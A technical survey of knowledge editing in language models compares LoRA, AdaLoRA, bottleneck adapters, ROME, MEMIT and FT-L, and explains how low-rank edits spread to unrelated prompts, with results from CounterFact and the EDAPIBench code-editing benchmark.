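# Side effects of low-rank and adapter edits on a language model's other knowledge, and restricting edits to selected layers

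## What a knowledge edit is and what low-rank methods change

Knowledge editing means changing one piece of what a trained language model has learned while leaving the rest as it was. A model stores what it learned in its weights, which number in the billions. Its training text stops at some date, so it misses later changes in the world. Retraining on newer text would update it but takes far too much computation for a single correction, so researchers look for ways to change a small part of the model in a few seconds.

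*Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model trained on older text, which may name Ilya Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist even though Jakub Pachocki has since taken over the post. The edit keeps the subject (OpenAI) and the relation (chief scientist) and changes the object from Sutskever to Pachocki.

Programming knowledge also goes out of date. PyTorch, a deep-learning library, has deprecated the function torch.svd() in favour of torch.linalg.svd() and will remove the old function in a future release. Code models trained on older repositories still suggest the old function. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) treats this as an editing problem. Given a half-written function that the model would complete with the old call, the edit changes the model so that it writes the new call.

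Zhu, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models*, describe each fact as spread over many weights, each of which can affect many other facts. When they trained a model only on the changed facts, without limiting how far the weights could move, it learned those facts well but got almost everything else wrong.

### Inside a transformer layer

Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks called layers. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers, the hidden state, for each one. Each layer has an attention part and an MLP, or feed-forward, part. The attention part adds information from earlier tokens to the current token's vector, using four weight matrices called the query, key, value and output projections. The MLP processes each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector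 by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original width.

Neither part overwrites the hidden state. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the state after layer l as

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where a(l) is what attention adds and m(l) is what the MLP adds. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. All later layers take their input from it, so an edit in layer 5 alters what layers 6, 7 and onward receive, even if their own weights are untouched. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, have to allow for this in their own method: they edit several layers from the bottom up and recompute the activations after each one, because the previous edit has already shifted them.

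### LoRA, AdaLoRA and bottleneck adapters

Fine-tuning is further training on new examples, and in its full form it adjusts every weight. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper form, low-rank adaptation. They freeze a weight matrix W and learn only a change to it, written as a product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

A low-rank update adds the product of two smaller matrices, B and A, to a weight matrix W. If W is d by k, then B is d by r and A is r by k, where the rank r is much smaller than d or k. For an input x, the modified matrix returns Wx + (α/r)BAx, where α/r is a constant. A starts out random and B starts at zero, so the update has no effect before training. After training, the scaled product can be added into W and the factors discarded, which leaves a model of the original size and speed. Hu and colleagues applied this only to attention matrices and left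 the MLPs frozen. On the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, using rank 4 on the query and value matrices reduced the storage for each adaptation from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

It is easy to read "few trained parameters" as "few changed weights". Take a matrix of 2048 by 2048, which has 4,194,304 entries. At rank 8, B holds 2048 × 8 = 16,384 numbers and A holds as many, so training adjusts 32,768 numbers, less than one per cent of the total. But the entry of BA in row i and column j is

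B(i,1)A(1,j) + B(i,2)A(2,j) + … + B(i,8)A(8,j)

and a sum like that is zero only by coincidence. All 4,194,304 entries of W can therefore change. The low rank restricts the pattern of the change (every row of BA is a mixture of the same eight rows of A) and does nothing to restrict how many entries it touches.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RoseLoRA*, consider this a reason why LoRA is poorly suited to knowledge editing. They also show that making the factors sparse does not necessarily make their product sparse. At rank 8, if one column of B and the matching row of A have no zeros and all other entries are zero, seven eighths of each factor is zero, but every entry of the product is nonzero. Their method limits the number of nonzero entries in each column of B and each row of A, which keeps the product sparse.

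LoRA gives every matrix the same rank. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *AdaLoRA*, thought this wasteful, since some matrices matter more to a task than others, and wrote the change in a form that makes rank easy to take away:

W′ = W + PΛQ

Here Λ is a diagonal matrix with r entries, P has r columns and Q has r rows. The form copies the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into independent directions with a strength for each. Computing this decomposition throughout training would be too slow, so Zhang and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss, ‖PᵀP − I‖² + ‖QQᵀ − I‖², which pushes the columns of P and the rows of Q to be perpendicular and have unit length. Each diagonal entry, with its column of P and its row of Q, makes up one unit of rank.

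AdaLoRA then ranks the units from all the model's matrices together and keeps a limited number of them. To score a single number w, it starts with |w × gradient of the loss|, which is roughly how much the loss would change if w were zero. It smooths this value over training steps and multiplies it by a measure of how much the value fluctuates. A unit's score is the score of its diagonal entry plus the average score over its column of P and the average score over its row of Q. At intervals, AdaLoRA sets the diagonal entries of the lowest-scoring units to zero but leaves their vectors in place, so a unit dropped by mistake can return. The number of units kept starts at about one and a half times its final value and shrinks during training. Some matrices finish with several units and others can finish with none.

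AdaLoRA works well for general fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues used it to beat LoRA on most of their language tasks at similar parameter counts. An edit should also leave unrelated answers unchanged, but AdaLoRA's importance score doesn't measure this. The score is based on the loss on the new examples, so a unit ranks high if it helps to fit them. Wang and colleagues note that AdaLoRA controls the rank of the update, but the update itself remains dense. In Lin and colleagues' tests, AdaLoRA acts on the attention modules of every layer.

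An older design leaves W unchanged and adds new parts to the network. *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP* (Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues, 2019) describes a bottleneck adapter that reduces a vector of width d to a small width m, applies a nonlinear function, expands the result back to d and adds it to the original vector. With its bias terms, the adapter has 2md + d + m parameters, or 34,824 for d = 2048 and m = 8. Houlsby and colleagues put two in each layer, one after attention and one after the MLP. Unlike BA, such an adapter can't be merged into W, because it is nonlinear. Its output enters the residual stream for every input, so the model's answers can still change even though the original weights are frozen. The word "adapter" has since taken on a broader meaning. *Adapters* (2023), which describes a software library for these methods, uses it for any small, separable set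 of trained parameters, including LoRA.

### ROME, MEMIT and FT-L

Studies of low-rank edits usually compare them with three methods built or adapted for editing.

ROME, from the first of the two Meng papers, treats the second matrix of an MLP as a lookup table in which a vector for the subject is the key and the subject's properties are the stored value. It computes a key for the subject and a value that produces the new answer, then changes the matrix in one middle layer so that the key returns exactly that value. The change has rank one, so ROME is also a low-rank edit. Unlike plain LoRA training, ROME uses statistics of other keys, estimated from Wikipedia text, to keep the change's effect on what those keys return as small as possible.

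MEMIT extends this to thousands of facts at once and divides the change among consecutive MLP layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model). ROME constrains the new association to hold exactly, while MEMIT fits a least-squares compromise between new and old associations. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) derives this difference from an objective that both methods share.

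FT-L is ordinary fine-tuning confined to the MLP of one layer, with a cap on how far any weight may move. Zhu and colleagues, who introduced the cap, found that the model does not learn the new fact if the cap is too tight, and that accuracy on the unmodified facts falls sharply if it is too loose.

### Five measures of an edit

The table applies the five usual measures to the two example edits. The OpenAI questions follow Huang and colleagues, and the code prompts follow Lin and colleagues.

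| Measure | Chief scientist edit | torch.svd edit |
|---|---|---|
| Edit success | The model names Pachocki when asked the edited question | The model writes torch.linalg.svd() in the edited function, svd_basis(points) |
| Generalization | It does so for a rephrased, yes-or-no or multiple-choice version | It does so when the same function has renamed variables and altered syntax |
| Portability | Asked where OpenAI's chief scientist was born, it now answers Poland instead of Russia | It writes the new call in a different program, a PCA routine |
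| Locality | Its answer to who the CEO of OpenAI is stays the same | Its completions of similar-looking code that needs neither call stay the same |
| General ability | Its scores on broad tests such as MMLU (exam questions) or GSM8K (school mathematics) hold up | Its score on HumanEval (short programming problems) holds up |

Names and definitions vary between papers. Edit success is also called efficacy, effectiveness or reliability, and locality is also called specificity. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) counts generalization as part of edit success. Portability, which *Editing Large Language Models* (2023) introduced, usually tests whether the model can infer a consequence of the new fact. Lin and colleagues test something closer to simple reuse, which is whether the model can use the same library call in another real program.

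Locality needs the most careful interpretation because most recent work measures whether an answer stayed the same, regardless of whether it was right. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026), for example, computes it as the share of token positions where the edited and original models make the same prediction. An edit that changed nothing would get a perfect score, so *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) treats locality figures as invalid when edit success is low.

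Testing general ability is a coarser check, because a benchmark of thousands of questions may include none closely related to the edited fact. Its average score can then stay steady even if the model starts answering related questions incorrectly.

A method can do very well on some of these measures and fail on others. GRACE, which Lin and colleagues also tested, stores edits in a separate codebook and uses it when an input resembles an edited one. On the code model Qwen2.5-Coder, in their benchmark EDAPIBench, GRACE reached 97.8% edit success and 99.2% locality. But the edit had little effect beyond the original prompt. The model wrote the new call for only 6.3% of the rewritten prompts and 2.8% of the prompts from other programs, compared with 5.1% and 2.6% before any edit. An edit can also fail in the opposite way, by spreading too far, and some tension between the two is probably unavoidable.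 *In-Context Editing* (2024) points out that locality favours minimal change to the model, while portability requires the change to carry over to related knowledge.

### ZsRE and CounterFact

Many of the published figures for factual edits come from two datasets. One is ZsRE, which Levy, Seo and colleagues (2017) built in *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* to train systems that extract facts from text by answering questions. Zhu and colleagues turned it into an editing test. One of their records holds the fact that the Della Pia Glacier is in Antarctica. An edit might change the location to Asia, and the test question is worded differently from the training question. In the version that Meng and colleagues used for ROME, each record has a statement, a paraphrase and one unrelated fact.

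ZsRE has two known weaknesses. First, it does not check that the model was wrong before the edit, and Huang and colleagues found that the unedited Llama2-7B already answered 37.5% of its questions correctly. Second, it tests for side effects with an unrelated fact drawn from a very large pool, so that fact is seldom close to the edited one.

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact to fix this. Each of its 21,919 records specifies an edit to a false statement to which the model assigns a low probability, such as that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. Each record also tests locality on neighbours, which are other subjects for which the original answer is true. After the Curie edit, for example, the model should still give physics as the field of other physicists. For the edited prompt and its paraphrases, the GPT-J scores below are the percentage of cases in which the new answer is more probable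 than the old one. For neighbours, they are the percentage in which the old answer is still more probable.

| Editor | Edit success | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| Fine-tuning one layer, no cap | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| Fine-tuning one layer, with cap (FT-L) | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

The three methods have nearly the same edit success. Fine-tuning without the cap changes the neighbours along with the target. When the cap is applied, the old answer is still more likely than the new one for more than half of the paraphrases.

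Measured side effects depend as much on the choice of locality prompts as on the choice of editor. When Meng and colleagues ran uncapped fine-tuning on GPT-2 XL, accuracy on ZsRE's unrelated facts fell only slightly, from 24.2% to 23.2%, but the neighbour score on CounterFact fell from 78.1% to 40.4%.

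## Why a small update reaches inputs it was not meant for

A weight matrix processes every token of every prompt, so a change made for one fact is present for all of them. LoRA's formula shows which inputs feel it. Leaving out the constant α/r, the edited matrix turns a hidden state h into

W′h = Wh + B(Ah)

Ah is a list of r numbers, each the dot product of h with one row of A. The dot product is large when the two point the same way and zero when they are perpendicular. Multiplying by B scales each column of B by the matching number and adds the results. So A determines which inputs the edit affects, and how strongly, while B determines what it adds to them. Li, Xu and Xu (2026), in *ALOE*, call these the address and the write.

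If B's columns are linearly independent, the low-rank update BA leaves a layer's output for hidden state h unchanged only when Ah is exactly zero. At width 2048 and rank 8, this requires h to be perpendicular to all eight rows of A. Such states form a 2040-dimensional subspace, but editing one fact does not constrain the hidden states of other prompts to lie in it.

### What training on one prompt does to A

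*Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models* (Zhu, Greenewald and colleagues, 2024) compared the A and B matrices learned by fine-tuning RoBERTa-large on several tasks. The B matrices resembled each other when the task was the same, but not otherwise. The A matrices hardly depended on the task, and those that started from the same random numbers resembled each other even after training on different data. Freezing A at its random starting values worked nearly as well as training it.

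That is fine for learning a task, where B can make use of whatever A happens to pick out. An edit also needs A to pick out little or nothing from other prompts, and the gradients contain no pressure towards that. Suppose the edit trains on a single hidden state x, and let g be the gradient of the loss at the matrix's output. The gradient for A is then (Bᵀg)xᵀ, so each step of plain gradient descent adds some multiple of x to each row of A. If A₀ is the random start and c collects those multiples, another state h gives

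Ah = A₀h + c(x·h)

The learned part responds to h in proportion to h's overlap with x, even when that response is unwanted. Because h does not appear in the loss, no training step reduces the response. An editor can add out-of-scope prompts to the training data, as Li and colleagues do to train gates to stay closed on such prompts, but ordinary LoRA training on one prompt doesn't include them.

Freezing A does not stop the edit from reaching other inputs. Gradient descent on an input state x then produces a B of the form u(Ax)ᵀ, where u is the direction to write, and the edit adds u times (Ax)·(Ah) to the output for any other state h. For a random A, that product is a noisy estimate of the overlap x·h, so even a state perpendicular to x typically receives about 1/√r of the change intended for x, with either sign. At rank 8, that is 35%. Optimizers used in practice rescale the steps, so the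 figure is only a guide. Still, it suggests that lowering the rank can make an edit less contained, contrary to intuition, because an A with fewer rows distinguishes inputs less well.

### A rank-one example

In a simple example, each hidden state has two numbers and A is the single row (1, 0). The edit changes the model's answer for OpenAI's chief scientist from Sutskever to Pachocki, and the edited prompt has the state (1, 0). A paraphrase has (0.8, 0.6), a question about OpenAI's CEO has (0.5, 0.87), and a question about who wrote the Polish poem *Pan Tadeusz* has (0.1, 0.99). The overlaps of these four states with the edited prompt's state are therefore 1.0, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1.

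Suppose that B's one column raises the score of "Pachocki" by 10 when the overlap is 1, and that later layers pass this increase on unchanged. An answer flips to "Pachocki" if the increase is larger than the answer's margin, which is its lead over "Pachocki" before the edit. The margins here are invented.

| Prompt | Overlap | Margin | Push | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited prompt | 1.0 | 6 | 10 | Flips to Pachocki, as intended |
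| Paraphrase | 0.8 | 6 | 8 | Flips to Pachocki, as intended |
| OpenAI's CEO | 0.5 | 4 | 5 | Flips to Pachocki, wrongly |
| Author of *Pan Tadeusz* | 0.1 | 3 | 1 | Stays the same |

A weaker edit would have left the CEO answer unchanged. The paraphrase's answer changes only if the full push exceeds 7.5 (6 divided by 0.8), and the CEO answer stays the same only if the push is below 8 (4 divided by 0.5), so a push of 7.7 gets all four answers right. But if the CEO question's margin were 3.5, the push would have to stay below 7, and no strength would meet both conditions. Training for more or fewer steps could not fix that, because the overlaps cause the problem.

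The *Pan Tadeusz* answer stays the same, but its margin falls from 3 to 2. If the margin had started at 0.5, the same weak push would have changed the answer. A locality test that compares only the top answers would miss the smaller margin. A cross-entropy loss on the new answer would miss it too, because it does not specify how the other answers should share the remaining probability.

The example makes editing look easier than it may be, because the paraphrase overlaps more than the neighbouring fact does. Li and colleagues tested whether this holds for real model states, using 632 CounterFact edits and, for each query, 16 prompts about the same subject with a different relation. They measured separation by AUC, the probability that a prompt the edit should reach scores above one it should not, with 0.5 being chance level. Raw activations gave 0.64, while addresses trained for the purpose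 gave 0.998. This suggests that the activations contained the information needed to separate the prompts, but that comparing them by plain overlap missed much of it.

### Real hidden states point in similar directions

Two random vectors of width 2048 are almost perpendicular. Their cosine, the dot product after scaling both to length one, averages zero and is typically about 0.02 in size. If the hidden states of unrelated prompts were this close to perpendicular, an edit made for one prompt would barely affect the others.

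Hidden states from unrelated inputs often point in similar directions, crowding into a narrow cone, a property called anisotropy. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) measured the average cosine similarity between random pairs of hidden states from 21 models. Among six representative models, the average ranged from 0.86 in BLOOM-560M to 0.99 in Qwen3-8B. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports averages above 0.90 for unrelated questions in several Qwen models, and *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) notes that code models are also anisotropic.

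Much of the crowding seems to come from a vector that all the states share. Holmström and colleagues cite earlier work in which subtracting the average state left the remainder much more evenly spread. If x and h both contain this shared vector, x·h is large whatever the two prompts are about, so the edit adds nearly the same thing to every input. With an overlap of 0.9, the *Pan Tadeusz* question would get a push of 9 instead of 1.

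The published cosines probably overstate this. They describe states between layers, while a LoRA-edited attention matrix usually receives its input after a normalization step, whose learned factors can shrink the shared part. An editor can also discount it deliberately. ROME does so with its statistics of other keys, and Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, worked out how much interference is left. After a series of ROME edits, the value returned for some other fact j has changed by

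Σᵢ p(kᵢ, kⱼ) δᵢ

where δᵢ is the change that edit i wrote and kᵢ is its key. The coefficient p is kᵢᵀC⁻¹kⱼ divided by kᵢᵀC⁻¹kᵢ. It is an overlap like the one in the example, except that C⁻¹, the inverse of the keys' covariance matrix, gives less weight to directions that many keys share. The interference vanishes only if p is zero, and it can accumulate as edits are added.

Hu, Cao and colleagues then measured p between 128 CounterFact subjects in 11 models. Most values were close to zero, especially in larger models, but every layer of every model had exceptions. In the first layer of GPT-J, p was 1.00 between "Vladimir Mayakovsky" (a poet) and "Vladimir Bukovsky" (a dissident), so an edit there that made French the native language of one would do the same for the other. It was also 1.00 between "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1", although different companies make them. Without the correction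 by C⁻¹, which plain LoRA training does not include, the activations the researchers examined in two Llama 3 models did not tend to be perpendicular.

There is direct evidence that narrow training adds a constant shift to a model's internal states, even on unrelated inputs. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares 33 narrowly fine-tuned models, 20 of them trained on synthetic documents containing false facts, with their originals. On the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts unrelated to the training, the middle-layer states had moved, on average, in a direction that revealed the training topic. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, translating the shift into words gave "Culinary". Removing the shift made the models worse on their training data and better on unrelated data, so it contributed to both the learning and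 the damage. Mixing unrelated text into the training mostly removed the shift, though sometimes the model then learned its target less well.

These models learned from many documents, and the study attributes the shift to what all the documents had in common. An edit trained on one prompt is a more extreme case, because nothing in its training data varies. Such an edit would very likely leave a constant shift too, although this experiment did not test single-prompt edits.

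### When every layer carries an edit

AdaLoRA, as Lin and colleagues used it, can change the attention matrices of every layer. To see how the changes combine, take two matrices in succession, ignore everything between them, and write E₁ and E₂ for their low-rank updates:

(W₂ + E₂)(W₁ + E₁)h = W₂W₁h + W₂E₁h + E₂W₁h + E₂E₁h

The first term is the original output. The last two come from editing the second matrix and disappear if E₂ is zero. W₂E₁h remains, because the frozen second matrix still acts on the change that the first edit made to its input. Freezing a layer therefore preserves its weights, but it preserves the layer's output only when the input is unchanged.

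In a transformer, attention can also spread the change to other tokens. An edit to a query matrix changes the scores that determine how strongly a token attends to each earlier token. The model exponentiates these scores, so adding 1 to one of them multiplies that token's weight relative to the others by about 2.7. A modest change can therefore give a frozen later layer information from a different word.

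*SeqLoRA* (2026), which studies image generators that learn one concept after another, gives an upper bound on the total effect. The bound multiplies the disturbance at each layer by the most that later layers could amplify it, then adds up the results. Disturbances in early layers pass through more layers. If each of twenty later layers enlarged a disturbance by 10%, it would end up 6.7 times as large, and if each shrank it by 10%, only 12% would remain. The bound covers the worst case and doesn't show whether disturbances grow or shrink in a given language model.

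Small effects can also add up without any amplification. Suppose each of thirty edited layers pushes the CEO question towards "Pachocki" by 0.2. Each push is far below the margin of 4, but their total is 6, so the answer flips. This assumes all the layers push the same way, which is plausible for a close neighbour because all thirty updates came from the same loss on the same prompt. For a prompt whose overlap is positive in some layers and negative in others, the pushes partly cancel, and with random signs the typical total would be about 1.1.

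In this simple picture, editing fewer layers does not by itself reduce harm, because the edit must still change the output for the edited prompt by the same total amount. If ten layers are edited instead of thirty, each must contribute three times as much, and if the CEO question overlaps by 0.5 in all of them, it still receives half the total change. Leaving out layers helps if the remaining ones separate the target from its neighbours better, or if their changes spread less on the way to the output.

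### Intruder dimensions

A second explanation of the damage is based only on the weight matrices. It uses the singular value decomposition of W, the form that AdaLoRA copies. This decomposition splits W into directions, each with an input side, an output side and a strength called the singular value.

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, decomposed matrices before and after training. Full fine-tuning mostly made small changes to the existing directions. LoRA often added a strong new one whose cosine with every original direction was below a chosen threshold, and they named it an intruder dimension. AdaLoRA produced them too. (New doesn't mean outside what W could already represent. In thousands of dimensions, a vector can be a mixture of all the old directions and still be nearly perpendicular to each one.)

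Shuttleworth and colleagues tested whether intruders cause forgetting by scaling them down after training. In a Llama 2 model trained on mathematics, reducing the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its size cut forgetting by a third and lowered test accuracy by 0.1%. Scaling down original directions of similar strength instead made forgetting worse. LoRA still forgot less than full fine-tuning in most of their single-task comparisons, but not at high learning rates. When they trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, intruders accumulated and LoRA forgot earlier tasks faster than full fine-tuning did.

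Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, predict how strong an update must be before an intruder appears. For each matrix they calculate

s* = θ̄ / (γσ₁(BA))

Here γ is LoRA's scaling constant α/r, σ₁(BA) is the largest singular value of the update, and θ̄ is a critical strength calculated from the singular values of W. If θ̄ is 6 and γσ₁(BA) is 4, then s* is 1.5, so the update would have to be 1.5 times as strong to create an intruder. An s* below 1 means the trained update should already contain one.

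Across 18 adapters, the formula's prediction fell within a factor of two of the measured threshold for 82% of matrices. Giving every matrix the median measured threshold of its adapter does about as well, at 83%, but the formula needs no such measurements. It also separated matrices with intruders from those without, at an average AUC of 0.89. Forgetting began close to the threshold. When Xie and Alanwar increased the strength of 16 adapters, the models' prediction of ordinary text became clearly worse at a median of 1.4 times the typical threshold.

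Changes to some layers can do far more damage than changes to others when a model is pushed well past its threshold. Xie and Alanwar doubled the strength of an update to a Mistral model, then applied either the changes above the threshold or those below it, matching the two sets in total size. Perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text, went from 4.9 to 9,340 with the changes above the threshold and to 39 with those below it. In Qwen and Llama models, the two results differed by a factor of only about 1.5. At normal strength, limiting the update layer by layer in Mistral reduced forgetting by 62%, but a uniform reduction of the same average size did about as well, so most of the benefit came from weakening the update overall.

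Nearly all of these adapters learned whole tasks rather than single edits. Lin and colleagues trained each edit for 30 passes at a learning rate of 0.005. That is 25 times the rate Xie and Alanwar used for their main adapters, though those adapters trained for 1,000 steps. Higher rates produced more intruders in both studies, so single edits may well create them too, but this is an extrapolation.

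Wang, Gu and Huang (2026), in *VeFA*, object to the cosine test. Reordering a network's hidden units changes the cosines but not the network's answers, so new directions could show up in the test even when the model has forgotten nothing. They propose comparing a direction with the whole space spanned by W's main directions instead. The objection matters more for comparing separately trained networks than for LoRA, which starts from W, and nothing in particular would make it reorder the units.

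### Overlap with W's main directions

Xiong and Xie (2026), in *OPLoRA*, measure almost the opposite of an intruder. Let Uₖ hold the output sides of W's k strongest directions. Their measure is the share of the update that lies within those directions:

ρₖ = ‖UₖUₖᵀΔW‖² / ‖ΔW‖²

Here ΔW is the update and ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. ρₖ is 1 when the update lies entirely along W's main directions and 0 when it has no component along them. Xiong and Xie compared LoRA with several variants on Llama 2, including their own, which projects the update away from these directions. Methods with a lower ρ₁₆ generally retained more on three held-out tests. PiSSA, which starts its update from W's main directions, had a much higher ρₖ than the others. After training on mathematics, it averaged 46.8% on three commonsense tests, compared with 49.6% for plain LoRA. The evidence is thin because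 they measured ρₖ on only one matrix, the query matrix of the first layer.

The two accounts appear to conflict. By Xiong and Xie's measure, an update is safest when it avoids W's main directions. Xie and Alanwar found that strong updates placed along those directions created no intruders at any strength, while equally strong updates in random positions always did. Both results can be true, because ρₖ is a proportion and does not reflect the update's size, whereas an intruder appears only when an update is strong and concentrated. An update can also do harm without creating an intruder, by distorting a direction the model already uses.

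Neither measure includes a hidden state. ρₖ covers only the output side, so it describes what B writes but not which inputs A responds to. These measures may predict general forgetting, but they can't predict whether the model's answer to the question about OpenAI's CEO will change, because that depends on Ah and on the question's margin.

### Interference does not require a store of general knowledge

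Lin and colleagues explain AdaLoRA's side effects differently. They write that its locality is poor "likely because" editing every layer modifies parameters that store general knowledge. They assume that the layers with high importance scores for every API (a library function that code can call) store this knowledge, so their remedy, AdaLoRA-L, identifies those layers and leaves them unedited. Xiong and Xie similarly assume that the strongest directions within a matrix hold the essential knowledge.

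The interference derived above would occur even in a layer that held no facts, because it follows from inputs sharing a matrix and having overlapping states. A high score for every API also doesn't establish that a layer stores anything. The score comes from squared gradients, so it shows that small changes to the layer's weights would affect the loss on all of those prompts. A layer that merely passes information along could score just as high.

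Both explanations can support avoiding layers that strongly affect every API, since a stray change there is risky whether or not the layer holds knowledge. They differ on which layers are safe to edit. If general knowledge is stored in the shared layers, editing the others should leave it intact. If overlap causes the side effects, editing a target-specific layer can do just as much harm whenever neighbouring prompts have similar states there, and a score calculated only from the prompts to be edited would not reflect that risk.

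## How much unrelated knowledge adapter edits damage

If overlapping hidden states cause the side effects, an edit should do most of its damage on prompts that resemble the edited one. Lin and colleagues used such prompts for the locality test in their benchmark, EDAPIBench. After AdaLoRA edits, all three code models nearly always learned the new library call, but they also changed their completions for about half of the similar prompts.

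### The EDAPIBench prompts

Lin and colleagues started from 145 verified pairs of deprecated and current calls in eight Python libraries, including PyTorch, TensorFlow and NumPy. They searched open-source repositories for functions that use the current calls and found 65,596. They used the lines before the call as a prompt and the line containing the call as the correct answer. They ran each prompt three times through each of three models: Qwen2.5-Coder (3 billion parameters), CodeGemma (2 billion) and DeepSeek-Coder (1.3 billion). For each model, they kept only the prompts for which it wrote the deprecated call all three times. This left 1,401 edits for Qwen2.5-Coder, 905 for CodeGemma and 1,072 for DeepSeek-Coder, covering 82 pairs of calls.

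The locality test used 100,000 random Python files from The Stack v2, a large collection of source code. CodeBERT, a model that turns code into vectors, selected the five prompts closest to each edited prompt, excluding any that contained the old or new call. The unedited model's completions of those five prompts served as the reference answers, and the edited model passes if it still writes the same call.

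This is a harder test than ZsRE's randomly drawn fact, but it may still miss the hardest cases. The edited model's hidden states determine the overlap, and CodeBERT's vectors are only a proxy for them. Even the closest match among 100,000 random files may not be very similar. In Lin and colleagues' example, one reference answer for the torch.svd edit is a call to self.nn(), which has no obvious connection to matrix decomposition.

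Each cell below gives edit success, then locality, in per cent.

| Editor | Qwen2.5-Coder | CodeGemma | DeepSeek-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 / 99.3 | 1.0 / 99.5 | 3.3 / 86.4 |
| AdaLoRA | 98.1 / 49.2 | 99.0 / 51.2 | 98.3 / 55.0 |
| LoRA | 24.0 / 5.5 | 3.2 / 8.5 | 7.7 / 8.5 |
| FT-L | 58.4 / 96.9 | 89.0 / 88.7 | 57.2 / 86.1 |
| ROME | 2.0 / 43.8 | 1.2 / 42.8 | 0.3 / 32.4 |

Locality is below 100% even without an edit because the models' outputs vary slightly between runs. DeepSeek-Coder's completions differ from its earlier ones on 14% of prompts. Relative to the unedited model, AdaLoRA lowers locality by 31 points on DeepSeek-Coder, 50 on Qwen2.5-Coder and 48 on CodeGemma.

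### LoRA's collapse

LoRA failed at both halves of the task, although it had the same rank (8), learning rate (0.005) and number of passes (30) as AdaLoRA. Its results look more like those of a broken model than those of an edit that spread too far, since a model with that kind of edit would have learned the new call and then written it in the wrong places.

BLEU scores measure how many short runs of tokens two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 100. On the locality prompts, LoRA's BLEU was 0.1 for all three models, compared with 85.8 to 99.2 before editing. On the edited prompts, BLEU fell from 37 to 40 with no training to between 2.4 and 9.7 with LoRA, even though each model had just made thirty training passes over the correct line of code.

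Lin and colleagues attribute LoRA's poor results to its equal treatment of every matrix, regardless of how much each contributes to the edit. That is unlikely to be the main reason. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, also gave every matrix they adapted the same rank (1), and their adapter learned 500 new facts perfectly. Their learning rate was 0.001, a fifth of the EDAPIBench rate. Unsloth's *LoRA Parameters Encyclopedia*, the documentation of a fine-tuning tool, lists a default of 0.0002, a twenty-fifth of the EDAPIBench rate.

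The same learning rate can also allow much larger changes in LoRA than in AdaLoRA. With Adam, a common optimizer, each step moves a parameter by roughly the learning rate, so thirty steps can move it by about 0.15. If every entry in a 2048-long column of B and in the matching row of A moves that far, each vector has a length of about 6.8 (0.15 × √2048), and their product is a change of strength 46. AdaLoRA's diagonal entry starts at zero, so it can reach only about 0.15. If AdaLoRA's penalty keeps the column and row at unit length, the strongest change is also about 0.15, some 300 times weaker. Real training should stop well short of these limits, and the constant α/r rescales them, but LoRA can overshoot by much more.

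A shared learning rate is therefore a poor basis for comparing the two. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) separately tuned plain LoRA and nine variants, not including AdaLoRA, and found that their best results differed by only 1–2%. The best learning rates differed much more, in one case by a factor of ten between LoRA and PiSSA. Of the 64 earlier LoRA papers they checked, 46 used a fixed rate.

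AdaLoRA's locality might improve at a lower learning rate. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) reports that lower rates preserved more of the original abilities of four one-billion-parameter models. But *CapTrack* (2026) found that raising LoRA's learning rate increased both learning and forgetting at each of three ranks. Its rates were at least 500 times lower than EDAPIBench's, so this trade-off may be different at EDAPIBench's rate. AdaLoRA learned at least 98% of its edits and could probably tolerate somewhat weaker edits, but Lin and colleagues report its results at only one rate.

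### Fine-tuning a single layer

FT-L had much better locality than AdaLoRA, but it also failed to learn more than 40% of the edits on Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder, which could have inflated its locality.

Failed edits explain little of the gap, however. On Qwen2.5-Coder, FT-L lowered locality by 2.4 points on average. Even if the 58.4% of edits that succeeded had caused all of this damage, they would have lost only 4.1 points on average, compared with AdaLoRA's 50. On CodeGemma, where FT-L learned 89% of its edits, the same calculation gives 12 points, compared with 48. (The failed edits might have done more damage if Lin and colleagues had trained them until they worked.)

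FT-L edited a single layer, but it also used a tenth of AdaLoRA's learning rate, limited the weight changes and edited an MLP instead of attention matrices, so any of these differences could explain its better locality. Confining an edit to one layer isn't enough to protect unrelated knowledge. ROME changed only the fifth layer and almost never produced the new call, yet its locality was even lower than AdaLoRA's. Lin and colleagues think methods like ROME do badly because they rely on a clear subject and relation, which the code before a library call doesn't provide.

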